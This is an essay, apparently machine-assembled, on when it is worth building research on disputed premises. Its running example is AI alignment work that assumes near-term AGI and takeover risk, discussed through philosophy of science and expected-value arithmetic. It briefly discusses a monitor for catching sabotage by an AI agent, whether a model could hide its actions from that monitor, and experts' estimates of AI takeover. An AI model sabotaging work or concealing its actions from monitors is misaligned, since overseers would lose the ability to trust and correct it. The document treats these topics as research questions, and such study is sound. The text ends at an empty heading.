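# Building research on contested premises: when it pays and how it goes wrong

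## What does it mean to build research on a contested premise?

Researchers often build on a claim that their peers still dispute, assuming it is true and working out what follows. Mathematicians have done this with unproved conjectures for more than a century. Much research in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, works the same way. Alignment researchers usually assume that very capable AI will arrive soon and that it may well take control from people. Many informed people reject one or both of these claims.

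Suppose an alignment researcher, Mara, plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, in three years. She has dropped a theoretical project that would have needed ten years and is building a monitor, a program that reads what an AI agent does on a company's computers and flags signs of sabotage. Another researcher, Jonas, expects AGI in about fifteen years. He suspects that a monitor for today's models will be useless by then, because engineers may be building quite different systems. He can accept her timeline and still criticise her work by asking whether the monitor would catch a model that hides what it is doing, which Mara can test by the end of the month. He can also dispute the timeline, but they may not resolve that disagreement within the three years.

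The date is a *contested premise*, an assumption that informed people dispute and that a body of research takes as its starting point. The term excludes assumptions that nobody disputes, which are ordinary background knowledge, and disputed claims that nobody builds on, which are only disagreements.

Mara's work is a *conditional programme*, a line of research whose results hold, or matter, only if some premise is true, whether or not anybody has stated it. If her monitor catches 90% of sabotage attempts by a given model, that figure is correct whenever AGI arrives, but it may be of no use to anyone if Jonas is right about the date. A forecast of how governments will handle AGI in 2029 depends more heavily on when AGI arrives, because without AGI in 2029 there would be nothing for it to describe.

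When Jonas questions the date, he is *reopening the premise*, examining whether it is true instead of working out what follows from it. People who are tired of the argument tend to call this relitigating.

### Three kinds of conditioning

Conditioning on a premise P means reasoning or acting on the supposition that P is true. Researchers do this in at least three ways, which are easy to confuse because they all begin with "suppose".

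*Logical conditioning* is the kind mathematicians use. Someone who proves a theorem of the form "if P, then Q" claims only that Q follows from P, and may think P is false. The theorem remains true even if P is false. It also provides a way to test P, because anyone who shows that Q is false has refuted P. Number theorists long proved theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. In November 2026 the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's AI model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved it. Theorems that assumed the hypothesis and nothing else unproved became unconditional that month, with no change to their proofs.

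*Scenario conditioning* is the study of a world in which P holds. A well-known example is *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's narrative about very fast AI progress. Interviewed on episode *50* of the AXRP podcast (2026), co-author Eli Lifland agreed with the host that many of the story's concrete events are individually unlikely, as they would be in any detailed account of the future. He and his co-authors had tried to get the most important points right. Nobody should hold them to the rest, because a story with ten details, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has about an 11% chance of happening as written.

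Someone who writes a scenario in which P holds need not think P is probable or defend every detail. They do have to claim that the scenario is internally consistent and that it is representative of the worlds in which P holds. The second claim is harder to defend. AGI in 2029 might come from one company with a long lead or from five companies in the same quarter, and a finding about the first case may not hold in the second. A reader who concludes "given P, expect Q" from a single scenario is assuming that Q would also follow in the others.

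Mara engages in *practical conditioning* when she chooses her work as if P were true, whether or not she believes it. Philosophers distinguish pursuing a theory (deciding to work on it) from accepting it (treating it as established). She may even think P is unlikely and still choose the work for its leverage, which is how much each unit of work would change the outcome if P were true. She is making a bet. If P turns out to be false, she will have wasted the months she spent, except to the extent that her results are still useful.

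A public example is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. The signatories write that it is hard to predict how much automating AI research will speed up progress, but they still ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing that progress. They want preparations for a runaway acceleration but do not assert that one will come.

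A person can do any one of these without the others. For example, Jonas could write an excellent scenario about AGI in 2029 and still continue his fifteen-year project.

### The arithmetic of a conditional result

Suppose Mara studies how AI companies adopt safety tools and finds that if AGI arrives within three years (P), there is a 70% chance that companies will run monitors like hers on the first AGI systems (Q). How likely is Q?

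That depends on P. Give P a probability of 0.4. Then P and Q come true together with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so Q has a probability of at least 28%. The words "at least" are there because Q could also come true without P. Suppose that with a later AGI the chance of companies using such monitors is 10%. That adds 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the total is 34%. In general, with the vertical bar standing for "given",

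Pr(Q) = Pr(P) × Pr(Q | P) + Pr(not P) × Pr(Q | not P).

Mara's research supplies only the 70%. The 0.4 has to come from forecasters or from a guess. There may well be nobody to estimate the 10%, since people who work on a conditional programme have little reason to study what happens if the premise is false. With only the 0.4 and the 70%, the probability of Q could be anywhere from 28% to 88%. The upper figure assumes that companies are certain to use the monitors if AGI comes late.

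Suppose Mara and Jonas agree on the 70% and the 10% and differ only about the date. Mara puts P at 0.8 and gets 58% for Q, while Jonas puts P at 0.1 and gets 16%. Mara's data cannot close that 42-point gap, however good they are.

Better research on the conditional question also changes the total probability less than one might expect. If P has a probability of 0.4, raising the estimate given P from 70% to 80% adds four percentage points to the total, while raising the neglected estimate given not-P from 10% to 20% adds six. Whenever P is less likely than not, the total is more sensitive to the estimate without the premise than to the one the programme is meant to refine.

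### How far people disagree about timelines

Some people who run leading AI laboratories hold *short timelines*, meaning they think AGI will arrive within a few years. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

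Ege Erdil, a researcher at the same company, has a median forecast of 2040 for "full automation", according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Hassabis's and Erdil's forecasts may differ partly because they use different terms. Patel's summary does not define full automation, and if the term includes physical work, it sets a higher bar than human-level cognition.

Vocabulary does not explain all of the disagreement, though. Patel asked both Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the probability above 50%. Patel summarized Erdil's estimate as about 20%, and Erdil himself said 10–20%. They disagree about how much AI can speed up AI research. Better AIs might use a fixed stock of computing power,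 and a roughly fixed stock of real data, so much more efficiently that they make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be highly confident of that. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expects present weaknesses, such as models' need for large amounts of data, to disappear soon afterwards. Yet both told Patel that the gap between their probabilities is not huge, and that society needs a workable plan either way.

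Erdil's own estimate seems to have moved. An earlier interview with Patel discussed a figure of another 30 years until remote work is fully automated, which Erdil specified meant literally everything that people can do remotely. Forecasters in general have had to revise their estimates in the same direction. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with strong records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Mostly only company leaders overestimated it, and only slightly. These results are evidence against dismissing short timelines as hype, but weaker evidence that AGI is close, since the forecasts concerned nearer milestones.

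Surveys show the same spread. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but framing such questions differently produces substantially different results. The review also cites a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the likelihood at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, and the success on it came fourteen years before the survey's deadline, though a single success does not refute a forecast of 30%.

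In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. AI may find new drugs faster, for instance, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them. They also question the evidence for an intelligence explosion. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks whose success is easy to check, and they see a "growing chasm" between performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first trials of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. Narayanan and Kapoor had laid the groundwork for this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, where they compared AI to electricity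 and the internet and objected to treating it as something like a separate species.

Their view, unlike Jonas's, is awkward for Mara. Even if she is right that AGI is three years away, the world could have longer than that to prepare, and her choice of project depends on the three-year limit for preparation at least as much as on the AGI forecast.

### How far people disagree about takeover

*Takeover risk* is the probability that AI systems gain control from people against their will. The broadest expert evidence comes from a 2023 survey, revisited in Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). In it, 1,321 AI researchers gave the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. This question is broader than takeover because it also covers disasters that people cause by misusing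 AI. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The answers predate every current frontier model. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey mentions a further round in 2024, with results "coming soon".

Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgments, and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among people. A student who asks a chatbot how risky AI is could easily conclude that the matter is roughly settled.

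*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is a policy preference, and someone could hold it whether they put the risk of takeover at 5% or 50%.

Individual researchers have given higher estimates during 2026. Gao (高), in *“AI风险吹哨人”作证*, reported testimony to the New York City Council in October. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several more estimates. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave two others, one reported by Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano* and one by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

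| Who | Outcome | By when | Condition | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | AI takes over human civilisation | not stated | not stated | about 1 in 3 | Gao |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly Anthropic | people lose control of AI | not stated | current path | over 50% | Gao |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | extinction | a decade | not stated | over 10% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
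| Geoffrey Irving, formerly Google DeepMind and OpenAI | extinction | not stated | not stated | about 50% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | extinction | three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Paul Christiano | AI able to overthrow the government exists | one year | no slowdown | 1 in 3 | Patel |
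| Paul Christiano | a disastrous end | not stated | companies press ahead as fast as they can | 50% | Mowshowitz |

These people are not a representative sample of the field, since several spoke publicly because they were alarmed. The rows also measure different things, and the most important difference is the conditions they assume. Williams's 70%, like Mara's number, is conditional. It applies if nobody regulates or slows AI. If there is an even chance of that, it contributes 35% to the overall risk. The rest depends on how dangerous a slower path would be, which the table doesn't include.

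Listeners easily leave out such conditions when they repeat a claim. Patel opened the conversation with Erdil and Kokotajlo by saying that Kokotajlo believes AI is likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo first corrected this, saying that people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs (AIs whose aims conflict with what people want) unless the companies slow down substantially. Even if Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on every date, they would still disagree about how well AIs far more numerous and capable than people would treat people, and whether it is a good sign that today's models mostly seem nice.

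Mara's programme needs both premises to hold, so their probabilities multiply. If she gives short timelines a probability of 0.5, and takeover a probability of 0.2 given short timelines, the world she is preparing for has a probability of 0.1. The 0.2 has to be the risk given early AGI, which may well be higher than the overall risk because fast progress leaves less time to find out whether control methods work. She can't simply replace it with the survey's median of 5%, which covers AI advances at any date.

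## Can it be rational to work on a premise one does not believe?

Mara assigns a probability of 0.1 to the world she is preparing for, so she can hardly be said to believe she lives in it. Scientists have often been in her position, spending years on theories they thought unproved or probably false. Most philosophers who have studied the practice think it can be rational, but they give different reasons, some of which fit her case badly.

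### Settled foundations and detailed work

Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that most research takes place inside a paradigm, a shared scientific achievement that shows a field which problems to work on and what a solution looks like. This research, which he called normal science, rarely aims at surprises. For example, several of Coulomb's contemporaries had predicted the result of his measurements of electrical force. Kuhn thought such work was valuable because it extends a theory's scope and makes the theory more precise.

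People who agree on their foundations don't have to defend them in every paper, so they can buy costly equipment and study very narrow questions. Kuhn wrote that a field with a successful paradigm solves problems that its members "would never have undertaken without commitment to the paradigm".

Alignment researchers can get some of this benefit by agreeing to take short timelines for granted. Mara can spend a month on her monitor's false alarms because nobody on her team asks her to defend the date. But Kuhn was describing foundations that hardly anyone in the field disputed and that detailed work could test, as when Coulomb's measurement could have contradicted the theory. Since no result about a monitor can contradict a forecast of when AGI will arrive, ten years of good work on monitors would leave the forecast no better supported than before.

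Kuhn also wrote that people who take up a new paradigm before it has produced many results must often act "in defiance of the evidence", trusting in what it may do later, and that those who act on taste alone often turn out to be wrong. He was mainly interested in which theory a scientist should work on. In *Kuhn and the Question of Pursuit Worthiness*, Šešelja and Straßer think he neglected another question, whether it would be good for the field if somebody worked on the theory. Jonas can think that work on Mara's monitor would be good for the field and still carry on with his own project.

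### Protecting a premise from refutation

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists are right to shield their central assumptions for a while. In a radio talk, *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), he described science as a contest between research programmes. Each has a *hard core* of claims that its members refuse to give up. In Newton's programme, these are the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Around the core is a *protective belt* of adjustable hypotheses, such as the number of planets and their masses. Newton's laws predict nothing about the night sky without such hypotheses. When a prediction fails, logic shows only that at least one of the laws or hypotheses is false, and members of the programme change the hypotheses and keep the laws.

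Researchers can protect a theory's central claims, its hard core, by changing other assumptions. Whether this is good science depends on what the change leads to. The encyclopedia entry *Lakatos, Imre* compares two cases. When Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed that an unknown planet was pulling it. Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist, believed that God had created the world in 4004 BC, and explained fossils by proposing that God had created them along with everything else. Both proposals saved the hard core, but only the first gave researchers something to look for. Astronomers used it to work out where to point their telescopes, and in 1846 they found Neptune there.

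Lakatos called Newton's programme *progressive* and programmes that make moves like Gosse's *degenerating*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), each new version of a progressive programme predicts something unexpected that earlier versions and rival programmes do not, and some of these predictions come true. A programme that fails either condition is degenerating.

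Suppose a group forecasts AGI by 2029, the year passes without it, and the group blames a shortage of chips. This explanation changes the programme's protective belt. The change is progressive if the group also predicts how fast AI will improve once the shortage ends, and the prediction proves correct. If the group only offers another excuse each time it misses a date, the programme is degenerating.

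Nobody can tell at the time which kind of change they are making. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what Newton's laws predicted, and an unseen body near the Sun would have explained the difference. No such body existed, and Einstein eventually showed with general relativity that the fault was in Newton's theory. Yet the astronomers who kept Newton's theory when trying to explain Mercury's orbit were reasoning just as others had about Uranus.

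Lakatos therefore asked for patience with young programmes, which may need decades before they predict anything new. He even thought it honest to stay with a degenerating programme and try to revive it, so long as the record of its failures is public. His friend and critic Paul Feyerabend objected that if Lakatos tells scientists to leave degenerating programmes, he will kill some that would have recovered, and if he doesn't, his rules forbid nothing. Feyerabend therefore called the method "anarchism in disguise". Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not advising anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the problem as still open.

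It also describes an appraisal that went badly. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, judged that research explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with research explaining them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn reported that scores had risen massively between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead. Lakatos's test can show how well a programme has done so far, but the result is weak evidence of how the programme will do later.

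### Pursuing a theory without accepting it

In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between pursuing a theory and accepting it. On this view, a theory can be worth pursuing even when the evidence for it is poor.

*Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (Fleisher 2022) illustrates this with stomach ulcers. In 1980, doctors agreed that excess acid caused them. Treatments based on that theory worked reasonably well, and an influential 1954 study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robert Warren had some promising results and began investigating bacteria anyway. They later won a Nobel Prize for showing that bacteria cause many ulcers. Fleisher claims that their investigation was already rational in 1980, when the evidence as a whole was against the bacterial hypothesis.

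The bacterial theory needed some merit other than the evidence to be worth researchers' time. Laudan proposed looking at how fast a theory has recently been solving problems. A new theory may have solved far fewer problems than its established rival but be solving them faster. But this rate depends on how many people are working on the theory. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) gives the example of general relativity, which stagnated from about 1925 to 1955 while most physicists worked on other things, and then revived spectacularly. By Laudan's measure, physicists should have dropped it. Counting problems solved per person would help. Ten people who together solve two problems a year are slower than two hundred who together solve twenty, but they solve twice as many per person.

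Dividing by headcount would not make the criterion work for Mara, because the main problem in her field is keeping control of AGI, and nobody can count that as solved until AGI exists.

Fleisher lists other reasons to pursue a theory, which provide little or no evidence that it is true. One is that the theory is easy to test. Most testable theories are false, but researchers learn something from a test either way. Another is that the theory comes with a good analogy, such as picturing the atoms of a gas as billiard balls, because the analogy suggests new predictions to check.

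Chemists made much the same distinction in practice long before Laudan. *Theory Pursuit* (Whitt, 1990) describes how, for most of the nineteenth century, many chemists worked with John Dalton's atomic theory without accepting it. Edward Frankland said he did not want to be a "blind believer" in atoms and could not accept the theory as true, but would keep using it "as a useful ladder". In the 1880s Jacobus van 't Hoff applied a stricter standard to the related theory that heat is the motion of molecules. He compared it to an investment that barely earned the 4% interest then current, and judged it not worth pursuing.

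Frankland took a fairly small risk in using atomic theory. Chemists can measure the proportions by weight in which elements combine, and use them to plan reactions, whether or not atoms exist. If Dalton had been wrong about atoms, Frankland would still have had most of his results. This case shows that scientists can use a premise productively for decades without believing it, but it does not show that a false premise would always do so little damage.

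### Advocates who do not believe

Frankland only used his theory, but other researchers also argue for theirs, sometimes fiercely. In *Rational Endorsement*, Fleisher asks whether they can do so without believing them. He imagines Ellie, an entomologist who studies the brightly coloured Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic. On balance Ellie agrees, but few people are working on the idea that the colours are signals to other moths, so she takes it up. She defends it in print and sometimes asserts that it is true, though outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

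Fleisher calls this attitude *endorsement*. Someone who endorses a theory asserts it within a field, feels obliged to defend it, reasons from it, plans research around it and sticks with it despite contrary evidence. They must not know it is false, and they must be trying to help inquiry go well. It is irrational to believe a theory one thinks more likely false than true, but according to Fleisher it can be rational to endorse it.

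A field may gain from such people because contrary evidence is sometimes misleading, as the 1954 ulcer study was, and someone has to keep working on the idea long enough to find out. Opposition also improves arguments. Fleisher cites experiments in which groups that start out disagreeing reason better. Fleisher also cites a case study by Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt of the dispute over small skeletons found on the Indonesian island of Flores. Some palaeoanthropologists think the skeletons belong to a new human species, and others think they are modern humans with a growth disorder. The dispute led each side to look for new evidence and recheck old assumptions.

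One difficulty with endorsement is that stubbornness is useful only when the contrary evidence is misleading. In Fleisher's formal model, endorsing a theory raises its value to the researcher so much that the commitment survives even a large fall in the theory's probability. He does not say how large a fall should end the commitment.

The second difficulty is that outsiders may mistake a researcher's premise for her belief. Fleisher thinks that policymakers should usually defer to experts, but if Ellie writes in her papers that the moths are signalling, readers cannot tell that she would bet against it. This misunderstanding would do little harm in the case of moths. If Mara wrote "AGI will arrive within three years" without believing it, a government might act on the claim. She can easily avoid the problem by saying that it is a premise.

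### Why a field should not all back the favourite

Ellie chose her theory partly because few others were working on it. Philip Kitcher gave the classic argument for choices like hers in 1990, and Fleisher explains it along with a later version by Michael Strevens. Suppose theory A has an 80% chance of being true and theory B has a 20% chance. If every researcher works on A, the field has a 20% chance of missing the truth.

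Some invented figures show how much this matters. Let exactly one of the two theories be true, and let there be ten researchers. If a theory is true, one researcher has a 50% chance of establishing it, and each extra researcher halves the remaining chance of failure. So *n* researchers succeed with probability 1 − (1/2)ⁿ. The field's overall chance of finding the true theory is then

0.8 × [1 − (1/2)ᵃ] + 0.2 × [1 − (1/2)ᵇ],

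where *a* people work on A and *b* on B.

| Working on A | Working on B | Chance of finding the true theory |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 79.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 89.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 96.9% |
| 1 | 9 | 60.0% |

The tenth person to work on A adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, but would add ten points by being the first to work on B. That person can see this while still thinking that B is probably false.

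Kitcher and Strevens thought that ambition helps produce a good split of scientists across projects. Credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first, so a scientist who wants prestige has a reason to avoid a crowded project. Fleisher objects that people who care only about the truth should be able to make the same choice rationally, and counts a person's own contribution as part of the value of endorsing a theory.

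The result depends on diminishing returns. If each researcher instead added a flat ten percentage points to the chance of establishing a true theory, all ten should work on A, which would give an 80% chance of success. Moving one to B would lower that to 74%. A project that achieves nothing without a large team is also a poor choice for a lone dissenter. The calculation also leaves out what the two groups learn from each other, which models of communication among scientists cover separately.

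Even with diminishing returns, this argument justifies only a minority working on the less likely theory. The last row of the table shows the result when nine in ten work on it. Mara can appeal to Kitcher only if she knows roughly what everyone else is working on.

### Weighing promise against cost

Kitcher assumes that both theories would be equally valuable if true and would take equal resources to study. Duerr and Fischer want a fuller comparison, which they call the *virtue-economic* account. They take the idea from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought scientists should choose hypotheses economically because testing each one takes time, energy and money.

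They count as a benefit the prospect that an idea will develop the qualities scientists want in a theory, even if it lacks them now. These qualities include fitting the data, explaining a lot, connecting facts that seemed unrelated and leading to further discoveries. They weigh this benefit against the time, effort and materials needed to investigate the idea, which are usually less if it is simple or familiar. Some projects can be expected to be worthwhile whatever the result. From the 1980s, physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out.

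Duerr and Fischer offer no common unit for adding up these considerations, so competent, impartial people have to use their judgment and may reasonably disagree. But their weightings have to be consistent with their verdicts on other cases. Someone who dismisses one programme because nobody can test it, yet excuses the same fault in a favourite, has to change one verdict or explain why the cases differ. This limits what people can defend, though a determined advocate can usually find a difference.

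The account covers alignment research only in part, because Duerr and Fischer deliberately restrict it to the benefits of knowledge, such as explanation and understanding. Mara mostly hopes to reduce the chance that people lose control of AI, and a monitor that explains nothing could be well worth building if it reduced that chance.

### Faults that only a rival reveals

Feyerabend objected to a field settling on one set of foundations because he thought that some faults in a theory become visible only when people develop a rival to it. For example, astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not match Newtonian predictions, but they treated the mismatch as an unsolved problem within Newton's theory. After Einstein's rival theory gave the right orbit, the same observations counted as evidence against Newton's.

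Feyerabend's favourite example was Brownian motion, the constant jittering of tiny grains in water. According to thermodynamics as most nineteenth-century physicists understood it, water at an even temperature cannot keep pushing grains about. People watched the grains move for most of the century without realising that this refuted the theory, because the heat involved is far too small to measure. In 1905 Einstein calculated how far the grains should drift, using the theory that heat is molecular motion, which van 't Hoff had found unpromising in the 1880s. Experiments soon confirmed the calculation.

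Settling on one premise makes Kuhn's field efficient, but if Feyerabend is right, it may also leave the field's members unable to recognise evidence they already have against that premise. His point also strengthens the case for dividing a field. In the calculation above, the people working on B contribute only if B is true. If Feyerabend is right, they can contribute even if B is false, because they may discover what is wrong with A.

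Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as normal technology is a developed alternative to short timelines. Someone who expects AGI in three years sees slow adoption by companies as a delay that better models will soon end. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow even as models improve, so adoption figures can help decide between the two views. Mara would probably not use the figures this way if nobody had worked out the alternative.

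### The string theory dispute

String theory shows how easily people confuse pursuing a theory with accepting it. It holds that the basic constituents of matter are tiny vibrating strings instead of points, and it might unite gravity with the other forces of nature. Testing it directly would take energies far beyond the reach of any existing particle accelerator. It also has around 10⁵⁰⁰ possible solutions, and nobody knows which of them, if any, describes our universe. Even so, it was the dominant approach in its area for many years. The failure to find supersymmetry, a related idea, has since weakened it.

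The physicist Lee Smolin blamed groupthink and careerism for string theory's dominance. The philosopher Richard Dawid defended string theorists' confidence with three arguments that do not rely on direct tests: nobody has found a good alternative, the theory explains things it was not designed to explain, and similar theories have succeeded before. Cabrera, in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, argues that both sides confuse reasons to pursue a theory with reasons to accept it. If string theory is the only candidate, that is an excellent reason to keep working on it but a poor reason to think it true. Critics make the opposite mistake. Peter Woit complained that leading theorists choose to believe the theory instead of treating its lack of predictions as a reason to give up. But a lack of predictions is a reason not to believe a theory, and people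 can still work on it in the hope of finding some.

Cabrera argues that reasons to pursue a theory differ from reasons to believe it, because scientists sensibly work on theories they know to be false. Niels Bohr's model of the atom contradicted itself, and oceanographers use models in which the ocean is infinitely deep. Cabrera uses these cases to answer the objection that nobody should pursue a theory without a decent chance of its being true. The cost and ethics of the research also matter in deciding whether to pursue a theory, but they have no bearing on whether it is true.

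This answer shows that a premise can be worth using even if its probability is zero, but it is of limited help to Mara. Assuming an infinitely deep ocean is useful because real oceans behave enough like one. A plan that only works if AGI arrives by 2029 has no similar use if AGI arrives in 2045, so its author has to care how likely AGI is to arrive by 2029.

Cabrera's diagnosis also explains less of the dispute than he suggests. Dawid has said explicitly that he means his arguments as reasons to believe, so he has not confused the two questions; he disagrees with Cabrera about the answer to one of them. And Smolin, as Cabrera notes, agrees that string theory is worth pursuing. He mainly objects that it gets too much of the field's attention and other approaches too little. Jonas could say the same about short timelines. He can grant that Mara's work is worth doing, and that she need not believe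 her premise to do it, but still object if nine in ten of their colleagues are doing it too.

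## When is an unlikely premise worth working on?

To show that too many colleagues share Mara's premise, Jonas would need to know how many share it and how much good each kind of work would do if its premise were true. If work on early AGI would do enough good in that case, it could deserve most of the field's effort even though early AGI is unlikely.

### The leverage rule

Suppose one project helps only if P is true and another helps only if P is false. Let *p* be the probability of P. A project's leverage is the good done by a month of work on it. Let *L₁* be the first project's leverage if P is true and *L₂* the second's if P is false.

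A month on the first project does *L₁* of good with probability *p* and none otherwise, so its expected value is *p* × *L₁*. By the same reasoning, a month on the second is worth (1 − *p*) × *L₂*. The first project is better when

*p* × *L₁* > (1 − *p*) × *L₂*.

Dividing both sides by *p* × *L₂* gives

*L₁* / *L₂* > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

The right-hand side is the odds against P. If *p* is 0.2, the odds are four to one, so work on P needs more than four times the leverage of the alternative. If *p* is 0.5, any advantage is enough, and if *p* is 0.01, work on P needs more than 99 times the leverage.

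Mara gives her world a probability of 0.1. In most of the other worlds AI never threatens to take over, so Jonas's work to prevent a takeover achieves nothing. If his project were useful in all of them, her monitor would need more than nine times its leverage. Suppose Mara gives later AGI a probability of 0.5, and thinks the chance of takeover is 0.1 if AGI does come later. The world Jonas is preparing for then has a probability of 0.05. Her world is twice as likely, so she should prefer her monitor even if it has only slightly more than half the leverage of his project.

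In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney similarly argues that people who think the overall risk is low should mostly prepare for early AGI if they think most of that risk comes from AGI arriving unusually early.

### How to split the effort

The rule ignores diminishing returns, so taken literally it would send everyone to whichever project ranks highest. Kitcher's case for dividing a field also depends on diminishing returns. One common model is *logarithmic returns*, where each doubling of effort adds the same amount. Going from 10 people to 20 then helps as much as going from 20 to 40, and when *n* people are already at work, one more adds an amount proportional to 1/*n*.

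Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work on it has roughly the same chance of being the one that solves it. Such a problem might take ten researcher-years or ten thousand.

Suppose a field puts a share *x* of its effort into P and the rest into the alternative. Let *p* be 0.2 and let the leverage ratio be 6, now measured at equal levels of effort. Apart from a constant, the expected value is

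0.2 × 6 × ln(*x*) + 0.8 × ln(1 − *x*).

At the best split, nobody can gain by moving a little effort from one side to the other, so the marginal returns are equal:

1.2 / *x* = 0.8 / (1 − *x*).

The solution is *x* = 0.6, so 60% of the field should work on P. Without diminishing returns, the whole field should work on P, because the leverage ratio of 6 exceeds the required 4. With diminishing returns, the best share for any probability *p* and leverage ratio *R* is *pR* / (*pR* + 1 − *p*).

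| Probability of P | Ratio at which P deserves half the effort | Best share for P if the ratio is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 86% |

At the old threshold, P should now get half of the effort. If the two kinds of work have equal leverage, P's best share of the effort equals the probability that P is true.

The formula always gives a project some effort, because the logarithm falls without limit as effort approaches zero. For very unlikely premises this is an artefact, since the best share may be a thousandth of one person's time.

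### Counting everyone else's work

The 60% is a target for the whole field. Suppose 80 of the field's 100 researchers already work on P. One more person on P adds 1.2/80, or 0.015, while one more on the alternative adds 0.8/20, or 0.04, so a newcomer does 2.7 times as much good by working on the alternative. If only 30 were working on P, the newcomer would do 3.5 times as much good by joining them. Two people who agree on the probability and the leverage ratio can still make opposite choices because one of them is wrong about how many others work on P.

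Future colleagues count too. In Cotton-Barratt's model, the relevant total is all the work a problem will receive before somebody needs the solution. Less time means less work, so an extra month counts for more. He used this to compare AI safety work aimed at human-level AI within 20 years with work aimed at its arrival 20 to 70 years away, and collected estimates of three ratios from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median estimates were that

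- early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI;
- an extra unit of present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem;
- the later problem would receive 10 times as much work in total.

Multiplying them gives 3.3, so work on early AI came out about three times as valuable. It also passes the leverage rule, because the leverage ratio of 15 (1.5 × 10) exceeds the odds against early AI, which are about 4.5 to one.

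The individual estimates varied so much that this result is fragile. Combining the lowest estimate of each ratio gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives about 150.

The model also assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt therefore built a second model, which assumes that a field grows in proportion to its current size, so 1% more work today means 1% more at every later date. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% is worth the same whatever the total, so the extra years no longer affect the comparison, which depends only on the probabilities and the amount of work already done on each problem. On the median estimates, work on later AI is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models. If so, neither kind of work is hundreds of times better than the other, and a very good opportunity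 in one will often beat a typical opportunity in the other.

Uncertainty about the field's growth also weakens the argument from neglect. Suppose that if AGI comes late, the field is equally likely to stay its present size or to grow a hundredfold. Jonas's month of work would count in full if the field stays small and for a hundredth if it grows, for an average of about half. Using the field's average size, about fifty times its present size, would give only a fiftieth, but Cotton-Barratt notes that the quantity to average is one divided by the total work, not the total itself.

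### Do short timelines carry more leverage?

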